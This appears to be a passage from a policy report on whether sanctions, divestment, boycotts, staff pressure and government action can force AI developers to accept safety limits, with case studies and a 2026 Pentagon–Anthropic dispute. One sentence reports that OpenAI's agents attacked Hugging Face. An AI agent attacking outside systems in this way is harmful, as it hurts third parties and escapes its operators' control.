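North Korea made itself hard to coerce before anyone tried. At the end of the 1970s it chose a reactor design that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, so it depended very little on foreign suppliers. Disarming was also about the largest concession it could make, because its rulers see nuclear weapons as their protection against the United States and South Korea. After 2011 they could cite the example of Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear program and was overthrown that year.

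Even so, North Korea once made a limited concession in response to an offer. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium and stopped the oil. The reactors were years behind schedule by then, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

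The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test, and in 2016 and 2017 it extended them to North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. By then the Council was asking North Korea to give up weapons it already had, a larger demand than asking it not to build them. When President Trump set out to persuade Kim Jong-un to disarm in 2018, most nuclear experts thought it was too late, according to a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

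Felbermayr and colleagues count North Korea among the few countries that essentially all others had under sanctions in 2023. The sanctions are weaker than this near-unanimity suggests, because China handles more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade and fears North Korea's collapse more than its bombs. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) also describes covert trade among sanctioned states, often with Chinese support. China is a black knight in Drezner's sense, and its trade keeps S low.

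The sanctions did hurt North Korea. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the United States lifted most of the recent sanctions. Trump wanted more, and they parted without a deal. Since then North Korea has gained a second patron, Russia. North Korean soldiers and workers now replace Russians lost in Ukraine, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored the sanctions.

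### Russia

Russia is the only great power among the six targets, and it sells goods that other countries badly want. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system and restricted exports of advanced technology. They wanted Russia to stop the war and withdraw. After President Putin claimed to have annexed four Ukrainian regions in September 2022, he could comply only by giving up territory he had declared part of Russia.

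The sanctioning countries never tried to cut Russia off completely. They feared that oil prices would soar if Russian supplies vanished, so in December 2022 the G7 countries set a price cap, which let the oil flow as long as it sold at or below the cap. Russia found other buyers for most of the oil that Europe stopped buying. India went from buying about 2 percent of its crude oil from Russia before the war to more than a third within two years. Russia's trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023, and Chinese firms supplied many of the electronics and machines that Western firms no longer would. The new buyers demanded discounts and the new suppliers charged more, but this trade was enough for Russia to keep fighting.

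By late 2026 the damage to Russia's economy was plain. Growth fell from close to 5 percent in 2024 to 1 percent in 2025, according to Channel 4 News' *How Putin’s ‘deathonomics’ is keeping Russia’s war economy alive*, and some forecasters expected 0.4 percent for 2026. The budget deficit passed five trillion roubles in the first ten months of the year. Obozrevatel's *Война против Украины "давит" на российскую экономику*, relaying an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, reports that 28 percent of borrowers had trouble repaying their loans in August.

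None of this has made Russia withdraw. On 1 December Putin signed a 2027 budget that gives the military a record $208 billion or just under, 35 percent of all spending, according to Voice of America's *Бюджет Кремля на війну коментують у США*. The government has shifted the burden to people and businesses outside the war effort. The Atlantic Council's *Russia will sacrifice its civilian economy on the altar of the war* (2026) describes how it kept favouring industries linked to the war as bad loans accumulated. Recruits earn about four times the average pay in their region, so the war has raised incomes in some poor areas.

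Sanctions are not the only cause of the damage, and other events have offset their effects. In November, when petrol output fell by 24 percent, the governor of Russia's central bank acknowledged that Ukrainian strikes on refineries and other industrial sites had limited production. The war in Iran, however, drove up the price of oil, and the Kiel Institute, a German research centre, estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz brought Russia as much as $250 billion.

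Enforcement has also been weak. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says Russia earned $162 billion from oil between January and October 2026, and that tankers already under sanctions carried 58 percent of the oil in October. UA.News' *Нафтові доходи РФ за 10 місяців могли б профінансувати 65 тисяч Іскандерів* reports his forecast that Russia will earn between $112 billion and $174 billion from oil in 2027, depending on what Ukraine's partners do. The $62 billion gap equals about 30 percent of the new military budget. Sybiha was arguing for tougher measures and had reason to choose a large number, but even half that gap would matter.

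Sabatini and Isard note that the Trump administration stopped updating its sanctions on third parties in January 2025, and that Trump promised to lift sanctions to help reach a peace deal. The United States still sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies that October. But if Putin expects relief whether or not he withdraws, the sanctions give him no reason to withdraw, however much damage they do.

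The sanctions may still be limiting the war. The economist Anders Åslund told Voice of America that Russia can keep fighting, since it earns about $400 billion a year from exports and spends about half that much on its armed forces. This comparison overstates what Russia can afford, because most export income goes to companies and pays for imports. Åslund adds, however, that Russia can't increase its spending much further without access to foreign lenders, and to that extent the sanctions are working by denying it money for the war.

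### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to get countries to join. It required members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Without the restrictions, a country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and taken over the market that members were leaving.

The negotiators closed off that option. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to non-members or import their refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing the chemicals. A non-member that proved it was keeping to the limits was exempt from these restrictions. Relief therefore followed automatically from compliance, and non-members did not have to trust any government to grant it, so r in the inequality was close to one.

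The pressure also grew as more countries joined. Suppose joining would cost a country $30 million, while staying out would lose it $1 million of trade with each member. It would join once the treaty had more than 30 members, or more than 10 if the members paid $20 million of its costs.

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol paid into a fund that covered the extra costs of developing countries, which also got ten more years to comply. China and India had refused to join without such help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which had a lot of trade to lose because it exported cars and appliances, also joined in 1992. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

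Members hardly had to use the strictest bans, because few important countries were still outside the treaty when those bans took effect. This is consistent with a successful threat, but it also makes the threat's effect hard to separate from the effects of the money and the science. The ozone hole over Antarctica had alarmed governments since 1985. The American chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, was already developing substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Trade restrictions can't explain why the first members joined, because there were hardly any members yet to impose them. The first members had their own reasons, and they had some protection against acting alone because the treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

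LaForge and Orr's proposal that middle powers admit only AI companies that meet common safety rules would work in much the same way. But complying may cost AI developers more. Manufacturers could replace CFCs fairly cheaply, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent to sell.

### Dependence, demand and offer

| Case | Demand and its cost | What senders withheld | Could the target replace it? | Offer | Result | Other causes |
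|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | End weapons work; moderate while protection lasted | Security, reactor fuel, arms | No | Continued protection | Both stopped, restarted and stopped again | Changes of leader |
| Libya | Surrender weapons programmes; fairly low | Investment, oil technology, diplomatic ties | Partly | End of sanctions, Gaddafi stays | Complied | Fear of invasion |
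| South Africa | End white rule; very high | Arms, oil, trade, credit | Mostly, except credit | Published conditions for relief | Small reforms, then negotiations after five years | Internal resistance, end of the Cold War |
| North Korea | Disarm; very high | Almost all legal trade | Partly, through China | Fuel and reactors in 1994, little since | Froze plutonium for eight years, then built weapons | War fears, Libya's fate |
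| Russia | Leave Ukraine; very high | Reserves, technology, finance | Largely, through China and India | Vague and shifting | Kept fighting | Oil prices, Ukrainian strikes |
| Montreal Protocol | Phase out CFCs; low to moderate | Trade in CFCs and related products | Less and less as others joined | Money, extra time, automatic relief | Joined | Ozone science, substitutes |

The targets that gave way depended on the sender for something they could not easily replace, faced a demand they could survive, and had received a believable offer. Russia met none of these conditions, and North Korea had an offer only for a time. These cases support MIRI's emphasis on substitutes and Drezner's on the size of the demand and the promise of relief. They can't show which matters more, because the conditions mostly appear together.

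Changes within a single case are more informative because most other things stay the same. South Korea depended on the United States as heavily in 1977 as in 1975, and the demand had not changed, but it restarted its nuclear programme because compliance no longer seemed likely to keep US troops there. North Korea depended very little on the United States in 1994, yet it froze its plutonium production for eight years when the demand was limited and came with something it wanted. South Africa, by contrast, depended heavily on foreign credit from 1985 but did not concede the main demand until conceding looked less dangerous. In all three cases, the target changed its conduct when the offer or the risk of complying changed, while its dependence on the sender stayed roughly the same.

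Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and because their outcomes are well known, it is easy to call a demand "moderate" after the target has accepted it. The sample omits the countries that Miller thinks never started a weapons programme, which probably makes dependence look less important than it is. The United States was a leading sender in every case, so the cases provide little evidence about what weaker senders could achieve. None of the targets was a company, and the only great power among them refused.

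## Whether divestment, boycotts and shareholder votes change companies

Investors, customers and employees can press a company directly, without waiting for a government to act. But shareholders are usually easy to replace, which weakens their threat to sell.

### What selling shares does

When a pension fund sells its shares in a company, another investor buys them, and the company neither pays nor receives anything. Divestment campaigners count on an indirect effect. If enough investors want to sell, the share price falls until others will buy. If the company later issues new shares, it gets less for each one, which raises its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors. Some projects that would have been worth funding no longer are, so the company grows more slowly.

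Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how large this effect is. They compare a market in which everyone will hold any share with one in which some investors refuse "dirty" shares, those of companies they object to. The refusal raises the cost of capital of dirty companies, relative to clean ones, by approximately

**MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. V_D is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's value. γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse dirty shares, so γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of their wealth to other investors' wealth. ρ is the correlation between the returns on clean and dirty shares, and would equal 1 if the two always moved in step.

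The last term explains why the effect is small. Investors who buy the unwanted shares hold more dirty companies and fewer clean ones than they otherwise would. If the two kinds of share rise and fall together, this adds hardly any risk, so the buyers ask for only a very small discount.

For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen count as dirty the American companies that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its index of responsible companies. These make up 27 percent of the market's value, and their returns have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the clean companies. Funds with social or environmental aims hold about 2 percent of mutual fund money, and the historical risk premium is 6 percent. The formula then gives

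6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.44 basis points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that raised $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year. The first three rows below use their figures, and the last applies the same formula to a far larger boycott.

| Assumption | V_D | γ | ρ | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
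| Investment industry's highest estimate of γ | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Only companies that no socially conscious fund holds count as dirty | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Four fifths of investors refuse | 27% | 80% | 0.93 | about 88 |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that more than 80 percent of the market would have to take part before divestment had a significant effect. They also measured how share prices changed when FTSE added companies to its responsible index or removed them between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose by about 0.24 percent when companies joined, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a fairly weak test of what a mass movement could do, because little money follows the index. The largest fund that tracks it held $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion.

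The campaign against apartheid was much larger. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied its effect on American banks and corporations with South African operations. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around the day of some news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market, and treats the difference as the effect of the news. News of sanctions laws, shareholder pressure and companies' own decisions to leave had little discernible effect on the companies' value.

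Teoh and her colleagues attribute the result to how little business the companies did in South Africa. That makes it less discouraging for campaigners than it looks. A company with 1 percent of its sales in a country has little to fear from a campaign about that country, but it also gives up little by leaving, and many companies did leave. In the inequality, S and V were both small. The banks that stopped lending to South Africa in 1985 put far more pressure on the government itself.

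### Stigma, and the risk of making conduct worse

Defenders of divestment often concede that it has little effect on share prices. In 2013, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University compared the campaign against fossil fuel companies with earlier ones over tobacco, apartheid and the war in Darfur. They expected divestment to have little direct effect on large oil companies, because other investors would readily buy the shares. They thought stigma was the greater threat, because it can put off customers, suppliers and potential employees and make politicians more willing to regulate. Almost every campaign they reviewed had helped to bring about restrictive laws.

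Such laws could also make the financial threat real. If divestment convinces other investors that regulation is coming, they will sell out of self-interest and share prices will fall. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) models this kind of shift in investors' beliefs. The model makes the simplifying assumption that a collapse in share prices directly reduces fossil fuel extraction. It also leaves out the large reserves that governments and private owners hold, which no shareholder can sell.

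The historical evidence that stigma works is hard to judge, because a campaign with enough support to change the law probably reflects a shift in public opinion that would have put pressure on politicians anyway. People also remember the campaigns that grew large, which makes divestment look more effective than it is. This bias is the opposite of the selection effect in the sanctions data.

Raising a company's cost of capital can backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies polluted more when their financing costs rose, while companies that were already clean improved little when their costs fell. A company short of money tends to keep its old plant running and put off cleaner investments that would take years to pay for themselves. Hartzmark and Shue do not claim that ethical investing has raised financing costs so far, only that the consequences could be bad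 if it did.

An AI developer short of money might behave similarly, releasing a model sooner to bring in revenue or cutting safety research that has no immediate commercial use. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, but the possibility is a reason to prefer penalties that depend on a developer's conduct over those that just make the developer poorer.

### Voting instead of selling

Shareholders who keep their shares can try to change a company by voting. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares this with divestment and consumer boycotts. In the paper's model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care at least slightly about other people, whereas divestment and boycotts generally do not.

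Even shareholders who care only slightly about strangers can have reason to vote for a safety measure that costs them money. Suppose the measure would cost a company $10 million and spare the public $100 million of harm. A shareholder who owns 0.001 percent of the company would bear $100 of the cost. If she values preventing a dollar of harm to strangers at only a hundredth of a cent, the measure is worth $10,000 to her, so she votes for it. If she sells her shares instead, the buyer may care less, and the measure would lose her support.

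The result reverses when most investors care only about their own returns. The concerned minority then loses every vote, so leaving is more effective than voting, though neither generally achieves the best outcome. The model also assumes that votes decide what the company does.

Shareholder votes changed ExxonMobil's board in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of the company, won three seats with the support of the large index fund managers. The fund argued that Exxon's strategy hurt shareholders as well as the climate. Exxon promised to spend more on low-carbon technology, but in 2023 it agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Winning a few board seats is therefore poor evidence that a company has accepted a limit on its main business.

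### A campaign that won binding terms

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and labour groups had already drafted a safety agreement for the country's clothing factories. It needed four brands to sign before it could take effect, but only the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo had signed.

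After the collapse, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, gave the brands until the middle of May to sign a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Campaigners named the brands whose clothes the factories had made, and more than a million people signed petitions. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed on 13 May, and others soon followed. Some American universities later required the makers of their branded clothing to join. More than 200 companies eventually signed.

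The Accord ran for five years. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the result. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both settled, one of them for $2.3 million.

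Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Gap objected to the legal liability it might face in American courts. Together with other North American retailers, they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories but gave unions no share of control.

The brands were easier to pressure than an AI developer would be. The Accord charged each of them at most $500,000 a year for inspections, which was trivial for a large retailer, and it put competitors under the same rules. No retailer had to give up its main product. The Rana Plaza collapse had also made the harm hard to dismiss, and the unions took advantage of this by making a precise demand with a deadline, much as Schelling advised. Even so, two of the largest retailers refused once the terms became enforceable.

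The arbitration clause may be the most useful part for AI policy. A developer could sign a contract with a union, an insurer or a group of large customers that lets them take the developer to arbitration if it skips a promised safety test. Such a contract would be enforceable, unlike the White House Accord.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Frontier developers seem unusually vulnerable to pressure from investors because they need so much new money. Anthropic has committed to spending some $900 billion on computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. It raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, more than any company had before, and another $26 billion privately. Meta and Google are less exposed because they can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits.

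Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or sell computing power. A year earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and that Anthropic had agreed at the same time to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft and Nvidia also back OpenAI, as does the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

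Companies that both own shares in an AI developer and supply its chips have more leverage than any pension fund, since the developer could replace a shareholder far more easily than its supply of chips. They also have the least reason to use it, because a long pause in training would reduce both the value of their shares and their sales to the developer. Anthropic would probably resist a pause too, because it would still owe money for computing power it could no longer fully use.

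Ordinary investors showed little sign of holding back from Anthropic's initial public offering. BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment managers, asked for about $10 billion of shares and received about half. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital saying that his firm had made its largest request ever. That week an open letter had called for people to reject the sale, and protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq exchange in New York. The shares still closed 17 percent above the offer price.

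Some of the buyers are funds that track a stock index, so they do not choose individual companies. Intropic, a firm that analyses stock indexes, expected these funds to buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. An ethical investor who refuses to buy leaves more shares for them.

If divestment raised Anthropic's cost of capital by 10.6 basis points, as in the case where a third of investors refuse to invest, the $107 billion it raised would cost about $113 million more a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The comparison is rough because Berk and van Binsbergen's formula describes large groups of companies, and investors may find a single AI developer's shares harder to replace. But the true effect would have to be many times greater to change what Anthropic could afford to train.

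Fear of regulation seems to affect share prices much more than ethical selling does. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after the November midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell 6.4 percent, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors also worried that the industry's enormous spending might not pay off, so the elections can't explain the whole decline. Even so, the fall was far larger than any that researchers have attributed to ethical selling, and it fits Ansar and his colleagues' view that campaigns harm companies mainly through politics.

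Even a large fall in valuation may not force a company to change its plans. Prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, but after the fall on 5 November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Raising $81 billion would mean selling about 4 percent of the company at a valuation of $2 trillion, or about 6 percent at $1.3 trillion. The existing owners would dislike the difference, but it would not stop the company from building its next model.

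### Votes that founders control

In the United States, most shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore even one that passes. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked several companies to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. Its proposal received about 37 percent of the votes at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix in 2024. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and its proposal received about 21 percent of the votes in December 2023.

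These are high figures for proposals that management opposed, and a board may make some concession to avoid a larger revolt the following year. But the proposals fell short of a majority even though they asked for reports, which cost little. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on a limit on training that reduced their returns. Getting a vote also became harder in November 2025, when the American markets regulator stopped ruling on most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot that season, so companies could omit them with less scrutiny.

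No shareholder proposal can win a majority at Meta without the support of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares give him about 61 percent of the votes. Google's founders hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The shareholders had identified a serious risk to the company but could not make it act.

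Anthropic's structure is different but leaves ordinary shareholders just as weak. Its seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The people who bought shares in the flotation therefore cannot outvote the founders, even together. The class of shares meant for business partners carries no general votes, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

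The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors. It is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it could appoint directors who would, or who would insist on a pause. This gives a few trustees the power that Broccardo, Hart and Zingales hoped many mildly concerned investors would have.

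The same arrangement makes it harder for investors to push Anthropic to go faster. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. He and the other founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, although they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings. The structure allows them to keep the promise, but shareholders cannot force them to do so.

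Altman postponed OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO), probably until 2027, after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Investors who want safety conditions would do best to demand them before the IPO, while OpenAI is still asking for their money. They would have to act together, because Anthropic's IPO suggests that many other investors would buy shares without conditions.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

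QuitGPT began early in 2026 as a campaign against OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration. Futurism reported that its organisers objected to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political fund, and to the immigration service's use of a recruitment tool based on ChatGPT. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses.

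In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the boycott's organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They would end the boycott only after verifying that OpenAI had met these demands. None of the demands concerned the speed of AI development or the testing of new models.

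The campaign claimed 700,000 supporters in February, more than 1.5 million by the beginning of March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), and 2.5 million a few days later. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the last figure includes people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott online. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

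Independent data show a sharp but brief reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On 28 February, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones at almost four times the previous day's rate. The number of Americans using it fell 13 percent that day, but it was a Saturday, and the fall was only 2 percent compared with the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose 3 percent on the following Monday.

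The organisers later estimated that they had caused more than 200,000 people to cancel subscriptions, but nobody has verified this. At the standard price of $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that Altman had expected by the end of 2025. A source told Reuters that by October 2026 OpenAI was telling investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. The organisers also say that they reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares do not trade on an exchange, so no market price could show this.

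Most ChatGPT subscribers seem to have stayed through the height of the boycott, even those who could leave more easily because they already paid for an alternative. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed, as did 72.5 percent of those who had also paid for Claude.

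OpenAI did make one relevant change in early March, when Altman said it would add wording to the Pentagon contract against intentional surveillance of Americans. QuitGPT's organisers also point to his admission at a staff meeting that he had handled the deal badly. Employees and the press were also criticising the contract during the boycott, so it is hard to say how much customers contributed. Asked in an interview what QuitGPT had achieved, the organisers did not claim that OpenAI had fully met any of their demands.

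Anthropic gained more visibly than OpenAI lost. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and Lee found that Claude's revenue from in-app purchases rose by at least a quarter on each of two successive days. In surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0 percent to 4.4 percent, then stayed about level, at 4.3 percent, during March and April. That rise was modest and may have had other causes, since Claude's popularity may already have been growing, and ChatGPT's audience on phones was still about 60 times as large as Claude's.

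Customers may therefore influence developers more by rewarding those that adopt a limit than by punishing those that don't. If refusing certain military work attracts subscribers, the refusal costs a company less, and V falls. This only helps when customers can see the limit and care about it, which is more likely for a weapons contract than for the details of a safety test. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude also gives the subscription money to another frontier developer. Such switching could encourage the two companies to compete over their principles, but it doesn't help someone who wants both to slow down.

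A campaign aimed at large customers might do more with fewer people. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter of QuitGPT collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much revenue as losing about 4,200 individual subscribers.

### Staff as a scarce supply

Researchers who can build frontier models are much harder to replace than shareholders or subscribers, which gives them considerable power over their employers. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no legal duty to increase profits, dismissed Altman because they had lost confidence in him. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Altman returned after five days and that two of the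 directors who had dismissed him resigned.

This threat met every condition for successful coercion. OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, so S was very large. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because employees could leave without losing their careers. The employees clearly preferred to stay, so the directors could expect the threat to end if the board gave in. Their demand concerned a single decision, which the board could reverse in a day.

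Staff who wanted a pause in training would be in a weaker position than the employees were in 2023. Fewer of them would agree on the demand, and a rival that hired them would probably want them to continue the same work. The 2023 employees were also protecting the value of their shares, whereas staff who demanded a pause would be putting theirs at risk. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million of shares from each employee with at least two years' service. The flotation has since made thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper. That wealth gives them a reason to oppose limits, though an employee who has already sold enough shares can afford to resign on principle.

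In 2018, Google's staff got the company to limit its military AI work. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The contract was small compared with Google's revenue, so the concession cost the company little. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

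Individual resignations put less pressure on a company because it can usually fill the post. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and soon joined Anthropic. Altman accepted that OpenAI had more to do. Leike's move hurt OpenAI by strengthening a rival he thought was more careful. But when safety researchers leave, the company also loses some of the people most likely to object to its next decision.

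The July 2026 letter from employees of the leading developers was an appeal to the government. Refusing to work on a particular training run would be much stronger pressure, particularly if the few people who know how to operate it took part and said exactly what would bring them back. That leverage may not last, because Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to automate AI research, and as they succeed, fewer employees will be able to stop the work by refusing to do it.

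## Whether a government can compel an AI company

Governments, unlike investors, customers and staff, can make it illegal for a company to refuse their demands. They are also large customers, and in 2026 the US government used its buying power to try to make Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its models. Advocates of safety limits want the opposite, but the dispute is good evidence of how hard a government can press a developer and how a developer can resist.

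### The Pentagon's demand

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and by September it wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Those two barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

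Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons, and that AI could assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government can legally buy. The department said it had no plans to use AI for either purpose, but it objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to date the events that followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. The department threatened both to label the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the government can direct private production. Amodei pointed out that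 these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. That evening OpenAI agreed to supply the department. It accepted the lawful-use wording, but said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The deal made the department's threat easier to carry out, because the department no longer needed Anthropic's consent to get a capable model.

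On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. This designation lets the department bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

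Anthropic had some leverage too, because the military kept using Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran, which began within days of the breakdown. Anthropic chose not to use it. In a statement on 5 March, Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as the department needed to change suppliers. Cutting off the military in wartime would have confirmed the department's fears about relying on Claude.

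### Two courts and two answers

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and one of the two designations. According to NPR's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), she wrote that the government's conduct "appears to be classic First Amendment retaliation," meaning that it seemed to have punished the company for what it said in public.

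Lin made her decision final on 27 August. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), she found that the department had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. She also found that the designation went beyond the law it was based on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges Katsas and Rao took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works. In their view, training Claude to refuse certain requests therefore counted as manipulation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm.

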